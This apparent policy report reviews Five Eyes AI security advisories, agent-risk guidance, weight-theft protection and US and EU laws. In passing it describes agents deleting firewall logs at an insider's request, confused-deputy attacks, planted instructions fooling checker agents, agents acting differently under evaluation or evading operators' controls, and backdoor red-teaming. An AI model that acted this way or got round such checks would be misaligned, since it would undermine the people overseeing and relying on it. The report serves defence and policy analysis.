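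The agencies call the weights "the essence of the AI system" and recommend extra protection for them. Only a small group should have access, and sensitive operations should require two people. Software that accesses the weights should return no more data than a task needs. The contractor should switch off unneeded communication functions in the hardware, guard against emissions that could reveal data, and "aggressively isolate" the storage in a vault or a highly restricted part of the network.

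Several of these measures resemble those in RAND's third and fourth security levels. But RAND ties each level to a type of attacker, while the agencies don't specify an attacker or a test. They ask for hardware protections only "as feasible", so two contractors could both claim to follow the advice even if one were much easier to steal from.

The agencies also don't distinguish between secret and public weights. For an open-weight model, isolated storage protects only against tampering, unless the contractor has fine-tuned the model on its own data.

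### AI in power stations and factories

Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the valves in a water plant. A wrong answer from an AI system there can injure people. The December 2025 document sets out four principles for operators: understand AI, decide whether the job needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

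The firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can produce plausible but false information. Simpler predictive models already run close to the machinery, while language models are more often used in the business network, for example on data exported from the plant.

The agencies give a fictional example in which a company uses AI to predict when an industrial generator will fail. The system is meant to give 30 days' warning, reduce downtime by 25% and lower maintenance costs by 15%. The agencies suggest sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in. An attacker who took over the AI could then send false maintenance advice but would have no standing connection through which to operate the generator.

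False advice from the AI can still do harm if nobody questions it, so the agencies want staff to check it against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses, and to keep the skills they need to run the plant manually. They also recommend that operators decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they return the plant to ordinary automation.

Some products that operators buy for other reasons include AI. The agencies advise operators to demand a software inventory, find out where the vendor hosts its models, control whether the vendor may train on plant data, and insist on being able to turn AI features off. The law firm Pillsbury expects that vendors may have to disclose more about their models as a result.

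### The 2026 guidance on agents

CISA (2026) announced the agent guidance on May 1. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
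| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | A compromised scheduling component exploits old approvals to reach customer accounts, then billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way or obeys a malicious request | An insider asks an agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
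| Structural | Errors or attacks spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents accept invented results as true, and one picks a malicious tool that compromises another |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct who or what caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused it |

The categories overlap. The agent that deleted the firewall logs behaved badly, but it could delete them only because it had permission to change files across the whole system. The purchasing scenario involves what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. This kind of attack is hard to detect because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it is allowed to do.

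The agencies recommend more than 100 practices across four stages. At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a registry of approved agents and deny access to agents not on it. They should also divide functions among agents and decide where a person can interrupt the work.

While building agents, developers should test them in simulated environments and vary the conditions, for example by adding other agents or changing the available tools. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Developers should restrict agents to approved versions of approved tools and prevent them from changing their own privileges.

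At deployment, an organisation should give an agent little access and freedom, then add more in steps and take some away after failures. An agent that is unsure should stop and ask a person. Agents should have no write access to the logs.

While an agent is running, staff should monitor its tool calls and internal steps as well as its final answers. A person should approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt its own actions.

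These controls would give the company in the firewall scenario several chances to stop the deletion. The agent would have no write access to the logs, the system would check whether the insider had the right to give the order, and a person would have to approve any request to delete logs.

The agencies suggest using a second AI agent to check new tasks against policy, and several agents to check each other's results. These checks are weaker if all the agents run on the same model, since one planted instruction might fool them all. The agencies also want a person to approve high-stakes actions.

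### Only low-risk tasks, or low-risk tasks first?

In their introduction, the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but in their conclusion they advise deploying agents in steps, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". A bank whose agent has sorted routine emails for a year without trouble could let it start handling payments under the conclusion's advice, but not under the introduction's.

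The rest of the guidance fits the second version better. If agents were never to do anything important, there would be little reason to extend their freedom gradually or to set approval rules for high-impact actions. The agencies also acknowledge that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, so "only" already did not match practice when they published the guidance.

It is harder to know when an agent can move on from low-risk tasks. The agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. A year of sorting emails shows how an agent handles emails, and perhaps some attacks hidden in them, but gives little evidence of how it would handle payments. Until better tests and standards exist, the agencies want organisations to expect surprises and to value reversibility over efficiency. The bank could do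 this by starting with payments it can cancel within a day.

### How one recommendation became more specific

The advice on limiting what an AI system can do has changed a great deal since 2023. In the first guidelines, the agencies told developers to apply "appropriate restrictions" if an AI component could trigger actions such as changing files, which almost any company could claim to have done. The 2024 guidance added detail about who could access the model, but little about limiting what it could access itself.

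In December 2025 the agencies described an arrangement for industrial sites in which data flows out of the control network, the AI has no standing access to that network, and a person takes part when AI actively controls equipment. In May 2026 they added that each AI agent should have its own keys, hold credentials that expire when its job is done, and prove its identity before every privileged action.

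An auditor could check compliance with most of the 2026 version, for example by comparing the list of agents with the list of keys and testing whether a credential from the day before still works. But the agencies let each organisation decide how long a job may last and which actions count as high-impact.

### Later guidance

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). They were mainly concerned about attackers who use AI rather than attacks on AI systems.

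In October, Canada led guidance from the same five countries on managing the tokens that organisations buy from AI providers. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes two attacks that the guidance covers. In a denial-of-tokens attack, someone uses up an organisation's supply so that legitimate users can't get answers. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone runs up the bill, for instance by making a model process its own output repeatedly. The agencies suggest reserving capacity for cyber defence and slowing routine work, such as drafting emails, when demand peaks. They also advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual alternatives ready.

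Two other autumn documents for AI companies come from American agencies alone. One is the NSA, CISA and FBI's September advisory on distillation. The other, published on October 16, contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies encourage developers to bring in independent auditors and caution them against relying only on other AI systems to monitor the models under test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

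### The gap on state theft

Most of the series is for organisations that use AI, which is reasonable given that millions may use it and only a handful build frontier models. But those few developers hold the weights that a foreign intelligence service would most want, and none of the five joint documents explains how those developers should defend themselves against such a service.

Frontier developers who want a detailed plan for protecting model weights have to turn to RAND or the SL5 Task Force's draft, because the joint advisories don't provide one. The 2023 guidelines come closest in audience, since they cover developers. They warn that attackers may steal a model's weights directly or reconstruct its abilities through queries, but they recommend only standard security practice and controls on queries. The 2024 guidance has more advice on protecting weights, but the agencies wrote it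 for organisations running models built by others. The later documents barely cover weight theft.

There may be good reasons for this gap. Agencies can brief a few companies in private, and detailed public advice might reveal what the agencies know about other states' methods. Most leading developers outside China are American, so a British or New Zealand agency has fewer to advise. But when the advice is private, allied governments and the public cannot judge whether it is adequate or whether companies are following it.

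### Signs of uptake

It is hard to tell how much difference the series has made, because organisations don't have to report whether they follow the advice and the later documents don't say how many do. The number of signatories shows only how many agencies agree with it.

In 2023 the agencies asked developers to publish hashes and signatures for every finished model. Batzolis and colleagues found that no signing standard was widely used even in 2026, so uptake seems limited, though it may have improved from an even lower level.

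In May 2026 the agencies warned against sharing one key among several agents. In one case, at OpenAI, many research agents still shared a key two months later, at the time of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had contributed to the 2023 guidelines, so it must have known about the series.

Direct contact may work better than general advice, since six image datasets published hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. The agencies could measure the effect of their advice with little effort, for example by checking each year how many of the 1,000 most downloaded models carry a valid signature.

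### Why keep it voluntary?

One advantage of advisories is that governments can issue them faster than they can pass laws. The NCSC published the 2023 guidelines less than four weeks after the first AI Safety Summit, although the drafting must have begun earlier. Passing similar laws in 18 countries would have taken years, and some of the details would have been wrong by then. The agencies said little about AI agents in 2023, but by May 2026 they could publish a full guide to them without having to amend anything.

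Voluntary advice also makes it easier for countries with very different laws to sign the same text, because it overrides none of those laws. A company that sells in several of those countries then gets one set of recommendations instead of several conflicting ones.

Buyers can also make the advice binding by writing it into contracts. A power company, for example, can require a vendor to supply a software inventory and an off switch for AI features. The agencies encourage this in both the 2024 and the December 2025 documents. It works best for large customers, above all governments. A small-town water utility can't dictate terms to a global supplier, but it may benefit if the supplier has already changed the product for a larger customer.

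The main argument against relying on voluntary guidance is that it doesn't change the incentives that Nevo believes lead companies to spend too little on security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger is among those who want AI companies to face requirements.

Vague phrases such as "where possible" let each company decide how much is enough, and a list of more than 100 unranked practices lets it start with the cheapest. The agencies' 2024 advisory set clearer priorities by ending with eight measures they considered particularly important.

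The two sides agree more than it might seem about ordinary users of AI. A hospital already has reasons to avoid a tampered model or a runaway agent, so it may mostly need clear advice. Its purchasing power can also push vendors to prevent these problems. Advice and purchasing power are less suited to preventing the theft of frontier weights. If a foreign state copied the model behind a hospital's chatbot, the hospital would notice no change in the service, so it has little reason to pay more for a model whose weights are well guarded.

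## Binding rules and direct government help

A law can require developers to protect model weights even when their customers have no reason to pay for that protection. Most of the laws that apply in December 2026 only require a developer to publish a security policy and follow it, and they let the developer decide how strong the policy is.

If one developer promises to stop amateur hackers and does, while another promises to stop crime syndicates and falls slightly short, only the second violates a law that holds developers to their own security promises, although its weights are safer. A law that sets a required level of security avoids this problem, but the government must then choose the level and find people able to check that developers meet it.

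| Rule | Applies from | Who it binds | Duty on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Reach an "adequate" level |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a policy on protecting weights and follow it |
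| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same as California |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Adopt safeguards for weights |
| US defence policy law for 2026, section 1513 | Once the Pentagon has written the rules | Contractors that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Meet a Pentagon framework |
| UK code of practice and the European standard based on it | Published in 2025 and 2026 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Follow specific measures |

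### Europe's "adequate" level

The EU comes closest to requiring a security level. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

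A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 partly defines "adequate". Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others they should expect given what their models can do. The code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but a developer of a strong hacking model would find it hard to leave them off the list. A March 2025 draft had set RAND's third security level as the minimum, but the final text dropped that requirement.

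The code also lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every device that holds them, and checking the backgrounds of people who could access them. It exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

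Article 15 of the Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to address attacks including data poisoning and tampering with models. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for most such systems.

### American states and the Pentagon

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights from theft and alteration, though they may redact it to protect trade secrets or their own security. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer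 having to tell California.

New York's law follows the same approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois law may go further than requiring disclosure. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that it requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. To set a level of security, a law would also have to say which attackers the safeguards must stop.

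These state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 presidential order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Transformer reports that SpaceXAI is fighting a California AI law with arguments that could undermine transparency laws generally.

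Congress has used military purchasing to go beyond disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that section 1513 of the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework covers model weights and training data as well as software, and must address data poisoning, tampering and accidental data exposure. The most capable systems will face requirements similar to those for national security systems. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its contracting rules and its existing programme for assessing contractors' cyber security.

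A contractor that fails such an assessment could lose business, so this may become the strictest American rule on AI security. But the rule covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires, so a developer could build a well-guarded system for the military and keep its newest research model somewhere less secure.

The House version of next year's defence bill would add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators had not released the final text by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators had agreed to attach three measures on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

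### Controls that an auditor can test

NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use, divides security into more than 1,000 items that are specific enough for an auditor to test, unlike advice such as "protect the model". In August 2025, NIST proposed AI overlays, each of which selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and fills in the details. It planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

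For example, the catalogue has a general control for checking that nobody has altered software or information. An overlay could require a server to recompute the hash of every weights file before loading a model, and not to run the model if any hash is wrong. The auditor could then change one character in a test copy and see whether the server rejects it. Passing this test shows that the control works, though a state might still get in by a route that no control on the list covers.

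Britain published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security in January 2025. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that spring and a European standard in 2026. The code has 13 principles, each divided into provisions that set out what organisations "shall" or "should" do. One provision directs developers to release hashes of the model components they share, which the joint advisories had only recommended. The standard is still voluntary, and following it does not by itself prove compliance with the EU's AI Act.

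### What only governments can provide

Companies can't reach the highest security levels by obeying rules alone, because the government holds some of what they need. An intelligence agency may know, for example, that a foreign service has found a flaw in a particular brand of firewall. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not as a business decision for the companies.

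A presidential memorandum from June 2026 already directs agencies to help willing companies, including with vetting. Classified warnings are harder to share widely because recipients need clearances, and a warning specific enough to act on may reveal how an agency learned of the threat.

Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations for government help, which have progressed at very different speeds.

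In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA red team using only publicly available tools attacked American military networks and simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. Its success started the process that eventually produced US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne want similar red-team exercises for AI companies, in two separate parts. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the places where developers keep training data and models. Private machine learning specialists would start with some access and try to plant a backdoor.

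They separate the two because few people are good at both. The specialists would attack copies of the training system, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. They would start with every advantage, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose some each round until the defenders could stop them. The government would classify the results but share anonymised lessons.

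The programme would begin with one or two volunteers and add two or three in its second year. By the third, it could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, because later training may remove the planted behaviour. Because the exercise is split, it also doesn't test a complete attack, in which defenders might catch the intruders after they break in but before they plant the backdoor.

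The government's existing reviews of AI models test what an attacker could do with a model, but not how easily the attacker could steal it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Under a June executive order, the government also asks developers for access to powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains.

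**Standards.** NIST would write voluntary standards for three levels of protection, matching RAND's third, fourth and fifth. Each would cover both tampering and theft, so that companies don't face two competing sets of rules. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have done much of the groundwork for the lowest and highest of these levels, but official standards lag behind. NIST would work on the standards with CAISI, whose head, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to Transformer.

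Banking and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which members warn each other about attacks. Banerjee and Aarne propose one for AI, run by the Department of Homeland Security. Its members would be the frontier developers, their cloud providers and the security agencies. The White House's AI Action Plan also called for an AI centre, but for the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI rather than the companies that build it.

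The administration has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI companies, utilities and banks coordinate the repair of software flaws. Gold (2026) describes the programme, announced in July, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that it deals with flaws that AI systems discover. This is useful, but a developer that finds a spy in its training cluster needs a different service. SAFE, an industry proposal for confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, comes closer. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that over 120 organisations back it. SAFE would be independent of any vendor, but it can't supply classified intelligence.

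Law is another obstacle. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A long-term renewal was stuck in June, partly because of political objections to CISA, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that existing protections cover attacks such as data poisoning, so they want an explicit exemption for sharing information about them.

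Agencies such as DARPA, which funds risky military research, would hire three research programme managers. One would work on detecting tampered models, another on securing the infrastructure, and the third on limiting the harm a compromised model can do. The first would build on TrojAI, the government's research programme on backdoors, which has published its final report.

Congress has shown some interest in research on protecting model weights. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that a bipartisan draft bill from June would have required studies of the security of model weights and data centres. The narrower bill its sponsors introduced in July dropped both the studies and the renewal of the information-sharing law.

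### Penalties for distillation

The government can do less about distillation, because it can't stop a company from selling answers to a customer who uses a false name, but it can punish the distiller. In July, Transformer reported that the administration was considering sanctions, including putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict American exports to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios described distillation as stealing.

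The entity list doesn't prohibit Americans from using a listed company's products, and anyone who has downloaded Moonshot's open weights could keep running them. Transformer expects the listing to work mainly by deterring American business customers. The harm to Moonshot is uncertain, and a company with most of its customers outside the US might accept the loss.

Some members of Congress prefer to help the developers targeted by distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for NIST to write guidance on defending against foreign distillation campaigns. Guidance won't deter attackers, but it could help smaller developers that lack detection systems like Anthropic's.

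### Mandatory levels or voluntary partnership

Banerjee and Aarne favour voluntary standards because companies could choose protections that fit their risks, and government buyers would have a benchmark to demand. Anne Neuberger and Amodei want binding requirements. Until this year, Amodei supported only transparency laws because he feared that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would miss the real dangers. He now thinks those dangers are clear enough for rules like the ones for aircraft. Besides compulsory testing of models, he wants developers to protect weights strongly, test their defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers.

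*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stricter rules. Within six months, government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, much as the US already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most developed bill, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives and falls between requiring disclosure and requiring a specific level of security. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would have to publish and follow a framework that covers security for non-public weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The bill would require a specific level of security if those minimums included, for example,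 protection against crime syndicates, but it would add little to California's law if they called for only a paragraph on cyber security.

Any theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. A separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would also require reports of stolen weights, due within seven days of discovery, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

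The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed outside assessor to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd test for security, because a very useful model could pass with mediocre protection. RAND's question of which attackers the defences can stop is easier to answer.

Requiring level 5 of everyone would take tens of billions of dollars and slow research, so cost is a good objection to it. Cost is a weak objection to requiring level 3 of companies that have spent $10 billion on AI, because RAND thinks they could reach it within a year. A common rule would also protect careful American firms from being undercut by careless ones, though not from foreign rivals. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the best-known industry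 figure on cost, an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. The figure doesn't help much here, because it covers state AI laws of every kind and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use.

At the top level, the fines would be smaller than the cost of complying. The bill's maximum for most violations is $1 million per day, so a year-long violation would cost up to $365 million. A company considering only money might pay that instead of spending tens of billions on building a data centre.

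Strict rules could also protect incumbents. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposals would prompt new accusations that Anthropic wants to lock in its dominance. OpenAI has published its own plan for federal rules, which would adopt several state laws nationally and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks accuses the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

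The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds partly address this concern, because the heaviest duties would fall on the incumbents. Developers would not have to keep weights secret after publishing them. But the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods allowed a small company to build a dangerous model cheaply, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that company.

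The most serious objection is that **security rules give the state power over companies**. The White House has already used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit a release. It doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework for reviewing models before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A company that depends on officials' goodwill under secret rules may hesitate to refuse their other requests.

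Published law could restrain officials better than this kind of partnership does. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the limits described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

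No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. An administration might still claim different grounds, as one did with export control in June. Suspending a model wouldn't affect a stolen copy, so this power can't replace good security beforehand.

Trahan published a revised outline on November 19 that would let states keep laws at least as protective as the federal one. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the outline would also put assessors on site at companies that have spent $5 billion on AI in three years. The companies would choose their own assessors until there were enough licensed ones for the Commerce Department to take over the choice. Assessors would then be less tempted to please the companies they assess, but the department would have more influence.

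Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. The current bill has 11 co-sponsors and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
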